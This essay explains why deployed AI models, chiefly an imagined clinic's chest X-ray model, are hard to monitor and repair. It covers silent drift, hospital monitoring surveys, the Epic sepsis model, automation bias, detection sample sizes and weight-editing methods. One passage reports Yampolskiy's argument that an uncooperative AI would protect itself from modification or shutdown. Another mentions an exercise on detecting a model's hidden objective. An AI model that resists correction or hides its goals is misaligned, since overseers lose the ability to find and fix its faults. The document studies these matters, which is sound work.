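# Why AI systems are hard to correct once they are widely distributed or modified, and their users cannot monitor them

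## What it takes to correct an AI system already in use

Correcting an AI system already in use means finding a fault, repairing it, and getting the repair into every affected copy. Companies do this routinely with ordinary software. It is harder with AI systems, partly because the faulty behaviour comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote, and partly because the people who run a copy often cannot see that anything is wrong. The difficulty also depends heavily on where the copies are. A company can replace a model on its own computers at any time, but it may not know who has downloaded a copy.

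An imaginary clinic has two doctors and no technical staff. It uses a model that reads chest X-rays and flags the ones a doctor should look at first. The clinic downloaded the model for free, and a contractor who has since moved on adapted it to the clinic's needs. The model works well for a year. Then the clinic buys a new X-ray machine whose images have slightly different contrast, and the model starts missing some early cases of pneumonia. No error message appears. The flags still look right to the doctors, and the missed X-rays go to the bottom of the pile.

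The clinic is made up, but software of this kind exists. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, announced a family of medical models from Google that anyone can download, adapt to tasks such as writing chest X-ray reports, and run on a single graphics processor. They state that nobody should use the models without first validating and adapting them, and that the outputs should not directly inform a diagnosis. That leaves the testing to whoever builds the finished product, in this case the contractor. The problem with the new machine is also realistic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in medical equipment, patient population and clinical practice among the causes of decline in deployed models. It warns that significant harm may occur before clinicians detect the decline.

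### Learned behaviour and programmed rules

A programmer who wants software to flag fevers writes a rule that shows a warning if the temperature is above 38 degrees. If the rule turns out to be wrong, someone finds the line and changes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that most current AI models learn to do a task from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. During training, developers run the model on a very large number of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. The larger MedGemma models have about 27 billion weights.

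In symbols, a model computes an output f(x, w) from an input x, here an X-ray, and its weights w. Training looks for weights that make the average error over n examples small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the right answer for example i, and L measures how far the output is from it. This procedure does not guarantee good outputs for inputs unlike the examples. At the clinic, w is exactly what the contractor installed and only x has changed, so the model's outputs have become worse even though no one has changed the model. No single line of code can be corrected to fix this, because the behaviour is spread over a great many weights, which also affect how the model processes other images.

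Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. It is the usual way to adapt a model and a common way to correct one, because developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The steps of a correction

Someone has to notice the fault, report it, diagnose it, repair it, deliver the repair to the affected copies, and check that it worked there. These steps happen in order, and if the process stops at any of them, the fault remains.

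The clinic does not have the information it needs to notice a problem with the model. The doctors can see when a flagged X-ray turns out to be harmless. To find missed cases, they would need the correct answers (the "ground truth") for the images the model did not flag, which would require a radiologist to reread a sample of them or someone to follow up the patients. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the time and expertise for such manual review prohibitive, and adds that not all vendors monitor how their models perform locally. A published score cannot replace this review because it comes from other images. In an unblinded study that Google reports, for example, a radiologist judged 81% of the chest X-ray reports from the smaller MedGemma model accurate enough to lead to similar patient management. The clinic would still need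 a baseline from its own images to detect a drop in performance.

Good records can reveal faults that nobody at the bedside would see. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, tested a standard logging format with an early-warning model in an intensive care unit in Bern, generating 223,840 records on 212 patients. The records showed that the model's predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor looking at one such patient would have seen only a reassuring score. Medicine has no broadly adopted standard for keeping records like these. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) similarly reports that six hospitals running imaging models on their own computers were limited mainly by the infrastructure to route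 studies, display results, capture feedback and audit what runs, and less by model accuracy.

If one of the doctors does become suspicious, it is not obvious whom to tell. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with about 200 outside experts and with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability, and what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. They also complained that there was little incentive to report incidents. A useful report needs evidence, but usage logs may contain personal data that the clinic cannot legally share without consent. Reporting may therefore cost little money, but it requires permission to share the evidence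 and a recipient who will act on it.

Diagnosing a fault takes technical skill and access to the system. The cause might be the new machine, the software that converts its images, or the weights, and somebody has to run the same version of the model on old and new images to find out which. Access to the training data can determine whether a diagnosis succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A downloaded model has one advantage here, because an outside expert can examine its weights directly, whereas customers of a model on someone else's computers can usually only send it inputs and see its outputs.

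Some responses limit people's exposure to a learned fault without removing it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five, drawn from earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. The clinic could stop using the model on images from the new machine without outside help, but only if it knew that the problem was with those images.

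Changing the behaviour itself also takes data, resources and skill that a clinic may lack. Guidelines recommend updating clinical models with data from the site that uses them, but *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* notes that organisations in smaller communities may have too few patients for a meaningful update. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found shortages of technical infrastructure, dedicated staff and funding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a downloaded model into four groups: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers, who can fine-tune with modest hardware and public tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with means comparable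 to the original developer's. The same groups apply to people who want to repair a model, and the clinic belongs with the ordinary users.

Delivering the repaired model depends on who controls the copies. When the clinic checks the repair, it faces its first problem again, because it needs confirmed diagnoses from its own patients to tell whether the model catches the pneumonias it used to miss and still catches the rest.

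Users also have decent reasons to be wary of repairs. Golden and Pilgrim see an advantage in MedGemma's frozen parameters, which will not change unexpectedly, as those of a model accessed over a network might. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* likewise notes that corrections which modify a model conflict with the stability that reproducible research needs. A clinic that has carefully validated one version has some reason to refuse the next. However, a model with frozen parameters will not receive good fixes automatically either.

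### Who controls the copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three categories are enough for discussing correction. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over a network. A connected fleet consists of devices, such as cars, that users possess but whose software the maker can change remotely. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and change.

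| | Hosted model | Connected fleet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it in use | The provider can see requests and answers, but seldom what people did with them | The maker, as far as the devices send data back | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Who can change it | The provider, for all users at once | The maker, once a device connects and, in some cases, its owner agrees | Anyone with a copy, but only that copy and others made from it |
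| Who can withdraw it | The provider, by switching it off or going back to an earlier version | The maker can disable functions remotely or recall the devices | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; websites can stop offering new downloads |

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit how often they do, detect and investigate suspicious behaviour, shut out individual users, improve the safeguards, and retire the model altogether (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). It loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. OpenAI returned its hosted GPT-4o to an earlier version after a faulty update in April 2025, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it cannot do the same for the open-weight model it released later that year. O'Brien and colleagues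 had written in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that a correction can address a problem only if the model remains under the organisation's control. They added that companies with that control may hesitate to use it, for reputational, financial and legal reasons.

A host also has limited information. If the clinic had used a hosted model, the provider could have seen the X-rays and the model's answers without learning which patients turned out to be ill. If another company had built the clinic's product on top of the hosted model, the original developer might have known even less, since developers often depend on such companies to pass on information about use. A company can also download an open-weight model and host it for its own customers. That company can then correct its copy for all of them, but the original developer cannot.

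People who are permitted to change an open-weight model may not be able to. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that making a model available does not determine who can use it, because people also need resources such as computing infrastructure, and a form of the model that they have the technical means to work with. The same is true of repair, and although the clinic has the weights on its own computer, it has nobody who could change them.

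### Systems that change after release

The clinic's model has stayed as the contractor left it. Many systems do not stay as their developers left them, and a reprogrammed system is one whose behaviour someone or something has changed after release. There are five ways of doing this:

- fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training;
- editing the weights directly, for example by altering selected numbers or merging two models;
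- new standing instructions, meaning text that the deployer (the person or organisation putting the system to use) places ahead of every request;
- stored memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions that the surrounding software feeds back to the model;
- continued learning, in which the system goes on adjusting its weights from the data it meets in use.

Standing instructions and stored memory do not change a model's weights, only what the model receives along with the user's request. They are easier to undo, since someone can delete the text, but also easy to overlook. A technician who compared the weights with the original file would find them identical and could wrongly conclude that nobody had changed the system. Noori and colleagues therefore allow for snapshots of a model's state or memory in their logging format, because a version number alone does not record what such a system was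 like at the time of use. Without a snapshot, a developer who receives a complaint about a particular version may test that version and find nothing wrong, because the complainant's system no longer matches it.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment, and by whether they come from deliberate action, mistakes, the environment or the system's own self-modification. Yampolskiy placed undetected bugs and design mistakes among the dangers after deployment, although most of them would have entered the system earlier, and he acknowledged that the division is not clear-cut. The clinic's fault fits this scheme poorly because the scheme does not include gradual changes in equipment or patients. Its example of an environmental cause after deployment is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware.

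Yampolskiy also listed failing to make a system cooperative with its designers and maintainers as a design mistake made before deployment. An uncooperative system, he argued, would try to protect itself from modification or shutdown, which would matter most when someone had found an error and wanted to fix it. He offered no experiments, and he was writing about advanced future systems, whereas an X-ray model like the clinic's has no means of resisting modification or shutdown.

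## What users can and cannot detect

The doctors at the imaginary clinic had no sign that their X-ray model was missing pneumonias, and a clinic of that size would need more than a year of confirmed cases to detect even a fairly serious decline. Users with far more staff and money often have no sign of such failures either. Engineers who run machine learning systems for banks and online shops describe similar trouble, and many hospitals do not check most of their models after introducing them.

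### Why learned systems fail silently

Ordinary software usually stops or logs an error when it fails. A learned model that has become inaccurate still produces an answer for every input, in the usual format and at the usual speed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe this as silent failure, because the system makes wrong decisions without crashing. Standard monitoring tools check whether a system is running, so they do not detect a model that keeps running but misses cases of pneumonia.

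Counting the model's flags would not have helped the clinic much. Suppose the clinic takes 500 X-rays a month, of which five show pneumonia, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of the other 495. When the model catches 90% of the pneumonias, it produces about 54 flags a month, 4.5 of them correct, and when it catches 80%, it produces 53.5. The monthly total typically varies by about seven through chance alone, so nobody could detect a difference of half a flag.

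The outcomes that would reveal the decline often become known late, and sometimes nobody records them. A patient whose pneumonia the model missed may recover at home or go to a different hospital. Acting on a model's predictions can also remove the evidence of whether they were right. Leest and colleagues give the example of early treatment for patients whom a model rates as likely to return to hospital. If the treatment works, the patients don't return, and the records look the same as if the model had been wrong. Some teams in the study avoided this problem by using a control group, for whom the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. Others could not, because regulation or business risk stopped them from withholding action. A clinic could hardly leave suspected cases of pneumonia unflagged to test its model.

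Inputs are easier to monitor than outcomes because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. A program could compare the contrast of this month's X-rays with last year's, and it would probably have detected the clinic's new machine within days. But such a program can detect only some of the changes that matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the distribution of the inputs x, from concept drift, a change in the right answer y for a given x. The new machine caused feature drift. Concept drift would occur if doctors adopted a broader definition of pneumonia. More X-rays would then count as positive, but the images would look the same as before, so no check on them could reveal the change.

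Input checks also raise many false alarms, because data change all the time for harmless reasons. One engineer told Leest and colleagues that the trouble is that metrics "naturally go up or down", not that changes are hard to detect. The clinic could not tell from an alarm about contrast whether the model still worked on the new images. But the doctors would at least know when to look, and such an alarm is probably the cheapest monitoring a small user could install.

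### What specialist teams monitor

Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked participants to describe real incidents, including how each problem had surfaced and how they had found the cause. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked statistics about their models' predictions. Teams in only four tracked outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses. Participants in four sessions described organisational barriers to tracking outcomes, including slow feedback and products that gave customers no way to respond.

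Faulty data was the most common type of failure. One team discovered after a few months that a filter in its code had been excluding a quarter of its data. In five of the sessions, teams relied on someone who knew the business to notice that the outputs looked wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. This can work at an online shop where analysts look at the figures every day. At the clinic, only the two doctors could notice an error, and the X-rays that would worry them are at the bottom of the pile.

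Focus groups record only what people say they do. The researchers also recruited partly through online communities for people who run machine-learning systems, so the participants may well care more about monitoring than most. None of them worked in health care. But in all but one session they worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and nearly all were data scientists or engineers. A clinic with no technical staff is unlikely to do better at monitoring.

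An older survey suggests that many models in use were not monitored. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022. Of the 160 who answered the question about how many projects had monitoring, 33% said that models were monitored in less than a fifth of the projects that went into use, and another 21% said between a fifth and two fifths. When asked which aspects they monitored, only 13% mentioned fairness, which includes whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. The survey used a convenience sample, reached through partner companies and social media, and many respondents were in Brazil. The answers are also nearly five years old, so they are better evidence of early practice than of current practice.

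Companies have since brought out many monitoring tools, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in November 2026, including 39 tool websites. Of the 78 sources about a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Only one source covers monitoring for models that run on local devices rather than central servers.

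The tools also mostly address the easier problems. Nine sources in the review report difficulty measuring drift and separating it from normal variation, while 18 offer methods for doing so. Fifteen sources report missing ground truth as a problem, but only eight address it, mostly with substitute measures whose reliability is an open question. Thirty sources mention gaps in skills and organisation, nearly as many as mention the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause. A clinic that bought a drift detector would still need someone to set the thresholds and investigate the alarms, and the review found that people still do much of that work by hand.

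### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the clinic does collect confirmed diagnoses. It wants to know whether the model's sensitivity, the share of true pneumonias that it flags, has fallen from 90% to 80%. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

n = [(z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here n counts only patients who actually have pneumonia, because sensitivity is the share of those patients whose pneumonia the model catches. The normal sensitivity is p₀ = 0.9 and the reduced sensitivity is p₁ = 0.8, so the denominator is the decline, 0.1. Each square root is the standard deviation of a single result, where a result is 1 if the model catches the case and 0 if it misses it.

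The other two symbols express how sure the clinic wants to be. Setting z₁ = 1.645 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, since 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1.645. The test is one-sided because the clinic is looking only for a decline, not for an improvement. Setting z₂ = 0.842, the point with 20% of the distribution above it, gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. With the numbers filled in,

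n = [(1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 0.842 · √(0.8 · 0.2)) / 0.1]² = [(0.494 + 0.337) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

Among 69 pneumonia cases, a working model misses about seven and the faulty one about 14. The clinic needs about that many cases to tell the two apart, because the number of misses also varies by chance. If 1% of its 500 monthly X-rays show pneumonia, it sees five cases a month, so collecting 69 takes about 14 months. By then, about seven additional patients have missed a timely diagnosis because of the fault.

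To be sure of finding every true case, including those the model missed, someone would have to check about 6,900 X-rays. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each would need 230 hours.

Even 14 months is optimistic, because the formula works only if the original 90% is known exactly, and the clinic would have to estimate it from its own patients. Comparing two estimates with the same error rates takes about 157 true cases from before the change and 157 from after it, or more than five years of X-rays in total. The formula also applies only to a single test at the end. If the doctors tested every month and stopped at the first bad result, their risk of a false alarm would rise well above 5%, unless they used a method designed for repeated testing.

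A hundred clinics of the same size, running the same model with the same fault, would see 500 true cases a month between them. If they pooled their results, they would have 69 cases in about four days. They would still have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, so if confirmation takes three weeks, they would have an answer after about 25 days.

### Which hospitals check their models

Hospitals see more patients than the clinic does, and many have technical staff. Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey (summarised in McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for instance to estimate which inpatients were likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44%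 for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely both to have models and to test them. Nong pointed out that poorer hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which developers may have designed for quite different patients.

Hospitals that build their own models test them more often. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's team thought this was probably because building and testing take similar skills. If so, the hospitals that depend most on outside developers are the least able to check what they receive. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care, possibly because they wrongly thought the risks were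 smaller.

The following year's survey also covered monitoring after a model's introduction. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive models monitored at least a few of them, but only 58% monitored all or most. Another 18% did not know. The table shows the share of hospitals that carried out each check for all or most of their models in 2024.

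| Hospitals using predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (under 25 beds, remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |

Belonging to a larger hospital system matters more than location. The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, mostly because system members improved. The figure for independent hospitals fell slightly, from 44% to 41%, but this may be chance because few independent hospitals in the survey used models at all.

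*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but defined model users more broadly. It found that 33% of the hospitals that met this definition carried out none of the three checks for most of their models. Many of that 33% were nevertheless adding new kinds of AI, and 28% of them already used generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, within their record systems.

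These surveys probably overstate how much hospitals can detect. Respondents, usually chief information officers, were reporting on their own hospitals, and nobody asked them how many cases each check included. A remote hospital with 20 beds can truthfully report that it monitors its models and still see too few true cases to notice a fall from 90% to 80% within a year. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, finds that most hospitals share rural health care's shortages of infrastructure and trained staff. It adds that staff turnover, which is how the clinic lost its contractor, makes these shortages worse.

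Meanwhile, hospitals are adopting more AI systems that need monitoring. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year before. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than others to adopt predictive AI, but no less likely to adopt generative AI. Errors may be harder to count in generative systems than in predictive ones. A summary that omits a patient's allergy can read just as well as one that includes it, and a hospital would have to decide what counts as a miss before it could calculate anything like sensitivity.

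### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that Epic offered its customers shows how long a weak model can stay in wide use. Epic is the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, and its model scores patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so every hospital received the same weights whatever its patients were like.

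*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an outside test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Epic's model scored 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* calls far below the advertised performance. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

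Doctors and nurses at many hospitals had been using this model, and they see sepsis often. But a doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert treats the patient and has little reason to record that the model missed it. Only a research team with the outcomes of every patient was able to measure how many cases the model missed.

The Michigan result did not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. The model was fairly good in some places and slightly worse than guessing in others, and a hospital could not know how well it worked there without testing it locally.

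Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 inpatient stays at four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but results still varied a good deal between institutions, and most of the model's many alerts were false. The researchers recommend that every hospital using the model validate it locally. Local training probably makes this more important, because each hospital now has, in effect, its own model, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence about another.

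How researchers count the predictions also affects the result. Sepsis models update a patient's score repeatedly during a stay, but many studies judge the model once per patient, for example by the highest score. This method can count a patient as a success even if the high score came after doctors had begun treatment. A nurse has to decide how to respond to the current score without knowing whether a higher one will follow.

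### Whether people catch the errors

Where monitoring is weak, hospitals depend on the model's users to notice its errors. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at this, even in their own field.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

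In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. It fell by 11.3 points when they used a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, so the explanations did little to help them recognise the bias.

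Both experiments used artificial cases, with no real patients at risk. The mammography study also had a much higher share of wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate. This may not have made the task harder, because people who see an error every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than people who see one a month. The clinic's doctors are in a more difficult position than the participants in either study, because the model's errors appear as missing flags, which do not prompt anyone to look again.

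These results also make it less reliable to judge a model's accuracy by how often doctors overrule it, a common substitute when a developer cannot get confirmed diagnoses. If doctors accept most of the model's wrong suggestions, the rate stays low even when the model gets worse, and the developer may take that low rate as a sign of accuracy.

### Whether many users find faults faster

Wide distribution might make up for individual users' failure to detect faults, since one user may notice a fault that another overlooks. Open-source programmers have long relied on this idea, which Eric Raymond summed up in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If each use of a model has a probability q of producing a report of the fault, then N uses produce about qN reports, and N can be very large for a popular model.

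This works well for conspicuous faults. Users complained within days about the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, and if a model flagged every X-ray, doctors would notice the same morning. But q is close to zero for the clinic's fault. The model misses one pneumonia in ten even when it works as intended, so a doctor who learns of a miss has no reason to suspect a change. When the detection rate falls to 80%, each clinic misses one more case every two months. A hundred clinics together miss 50 more cases a month, which is plenty of evidence, but no single clinic sees enough of it to file a report. Having many users therefore helps with this kind of fault only if someone combines their results.

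Even then, whether users can detect a fault depends largely on whom it affects. The table applies the sample-size formula to several declines, assuming the same error rates as before and five true cases a month at each clinic.

| Decline in sensitivity | True cases needed | One clinic | 100 clinics pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% for all patients | 69 | 14 months | 4 days |
| 90% to 85% for all patients | 253 | 4 years | 15 days |
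| 90% to 80% for a tenth of patients, tracked separately | 69 from that group | 11½ years | 6 weeks |
| The same, but hidden in the overall average | 5,730 | 95 years | 11 months |

The last two rows describe the same fault. If it affects only a tenth of the patients, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, and a decline that small takes about eighty times as many cases to detect as the original one. Tracking the group separately, instead of pooling all patients, cuts the detection time from eleven months to six weeks, but someone has to choose the group in advance and record who belongs to it. Few do this routinely, judging by the low rates of fairness monitoring among practitioners and of bias testing at hospitals.

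A fault confined to one place is even harder to find in pooled records. If only the original clinic bought the new X-ray machine, pooled sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89.9%, and detecting that drop would take more than half a million true cases. Pooling would therefore hinder detection unless the records showed which machine produced each image. If they did, and ten of the hundred clinics had the machine, those ten would together see 50 true cases a month and could detect the fault in about six weeks.

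Pooling does not speed up the diagnoses. A hundred clinics could collect enough patients in four days to test a model that predicts cancer within five years, but they would then have to wait five years to see which patients were diagnosed.

The practical obstacles may be smaller than they look. A clinic would only need to share how many confirmed cases the model caught and how many it missed for each machine and patient group, not the X-rays themselves. The clinics would have to agree on what counts as a confirmed case, and someone would have to run the scheme, whether or not the law requires it. A multi-hospital system can do all this internally, which may be partly why its members monitor more. The provider of a hosted model at least knows who its customers are and can ask them for outcomes.

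For an open-weight model, there may be nobody who could list the participants. The formula for the pooled test is also valid only if every clinic runs the same model, but the imaginary clinic's contractor adapted its copy, and other contractors will have adapted theirs. Unless each clinic can report what its model came from and how it has changed since, a hundred clinics might be pooling results from a hundred different models.

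## Why a learned fault is hard to repair without side effects

Suppose the hundred clinics do pool their results and find, after a few weeks, that the model misses too many pneumonias on images from the new machine. Someone then has to change the model so that it catches them. Most of the difficulty is in doing this without making the model worse at reading any other X-rays.

A programmer who corrects a rule, such as the one for fever, can search the code for anything else that relies on it. Nobody can search a model's weights this way, and any change to them may alter the output for any X-ray.

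A short calculation shows when a repair disturbs something else. Let L_a be the error on a missed pneumonia and L_b the error on some other X-ray. Training on the missed case moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces L_a fastest, which is the opposite of its gradient ∇L_a. To a first approximation, the error on the other X-ray then changes by

ΔL_b ≈ −η · (∇L_a · ∇L_b)

where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the training improves both cases. If they point in opposite directions, the other X-ray gets worse. It stays the same only if the gradients are at right angles. In a large model this is roughly true of many unrelated inputs, which is why targeted repairs can work at all. The inputs most at risk are those that resemble the faulty ones but need a different answer, such as an image of a healthy lung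 from the same new machine.

### Corrective fine-tuning

The most direct repair is further training on examples of the right behaviour. For the clinic's model, someone would collect X-rays from the new machine, attach the confirmed diagnosis to each, repeat the training step above many times, and test the retrained model on X-rays not used in training. The clinic's shortage of confirmed cases is a problem here too, because training and testing need separate cases.

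Language models usually need an extra stage, since many answers to a question can be acceptable. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for models that produce toxic, biased or harmful text. The researchers first trained the faulty model to imitate, word by word, a safer model's answers to a set of prompts. They then trained it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to make the safer answer more probable relative to the other. They discarded pairs in which both answers were about equally safe, or in which even the better one was harmful. Imitation alone produced fluent text but only limited gains in safety, while training on pairs alone made the model safer but its text worse.

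Arif and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and trained a short prefix, equivalent to 50 word fragments, which the software places in front of every input. It adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters in the smallest Llama 2 model. The prefix made the faulty models about as safe as the models they imitated, with similar fluency, and a user who dislikes the result can remove the prefix. However, the method requires a model that already behaves properly, and nobody has one for the clinic's new machine.

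Training the weights themselves can do far more damage. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on statements they made false to ensure the model had not already learned them. GPT-J learned every one, but when asked about similar subjects, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one nearly 90% of the time, compared with 17% before. In another test, they trained a smaller model to place the physicist Pierre Curie's work in medicine, and after some kinds of edit it also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. Limiting how far each weight could move mostly protected the similar subjects, but then GPT-J applied the new fact to fewer than half of the reworded prompts.

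### Editing the weights directly

Meng and colleagues proposed changing the weights by a formula instead. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave a model the start of a sentence about a subject such as the Space Needle and recorded its internal signals. Then they scrambled the name, so the model tended to lose the answer, and restored the recorded signals one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring signals in the middle layers at the last word fragment of the name had a large effect.

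Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix by a vector that represents the subject gives a vector that represents what the model associates with it. To change the association, ROME replaces the matrix W with

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- k, the key, represents the subject. ROME averages the signals that the name produces after various short texts.
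- v, the value, represents the new association. A search finds the vector that makes the model give the new answer.
- C records how often different keys occur and how much they overlap. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the difference between the value the edit should produce, v, and the one the matrix produces now, Wk, scaled so that W'k equals v exactly.

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

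A tiny example shows the side effects. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The key is k = (1, 0), and the edit should turn it into v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and

W' = [0 0; 1 1]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But an unrelated input, (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). In general, the edit adds Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx to the output for an input x. Here that multiplier is just the overlap between x and k, which is 0 for (0, 1) and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8), so the side effect grows with the overlap.

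C is meant to protect common inputs. Suppose the sample behind C contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. C is then [4.24 4.32; 4.32 6.76], and the same edit turns (0.6, 0.8) into about (0.51, 0.89), which is much closer to the original. However, (0, 1) now gives (0.64, 0.36), although the simpler edit had left it unchanged. The formula has reduced the damage to a common input by damaging a rare one. This is a sensible trade-off on average, but a hospital might not want it for rare diseases, and a sample of encyclopaedia articles is unlikely to match the questions its doctors ask.

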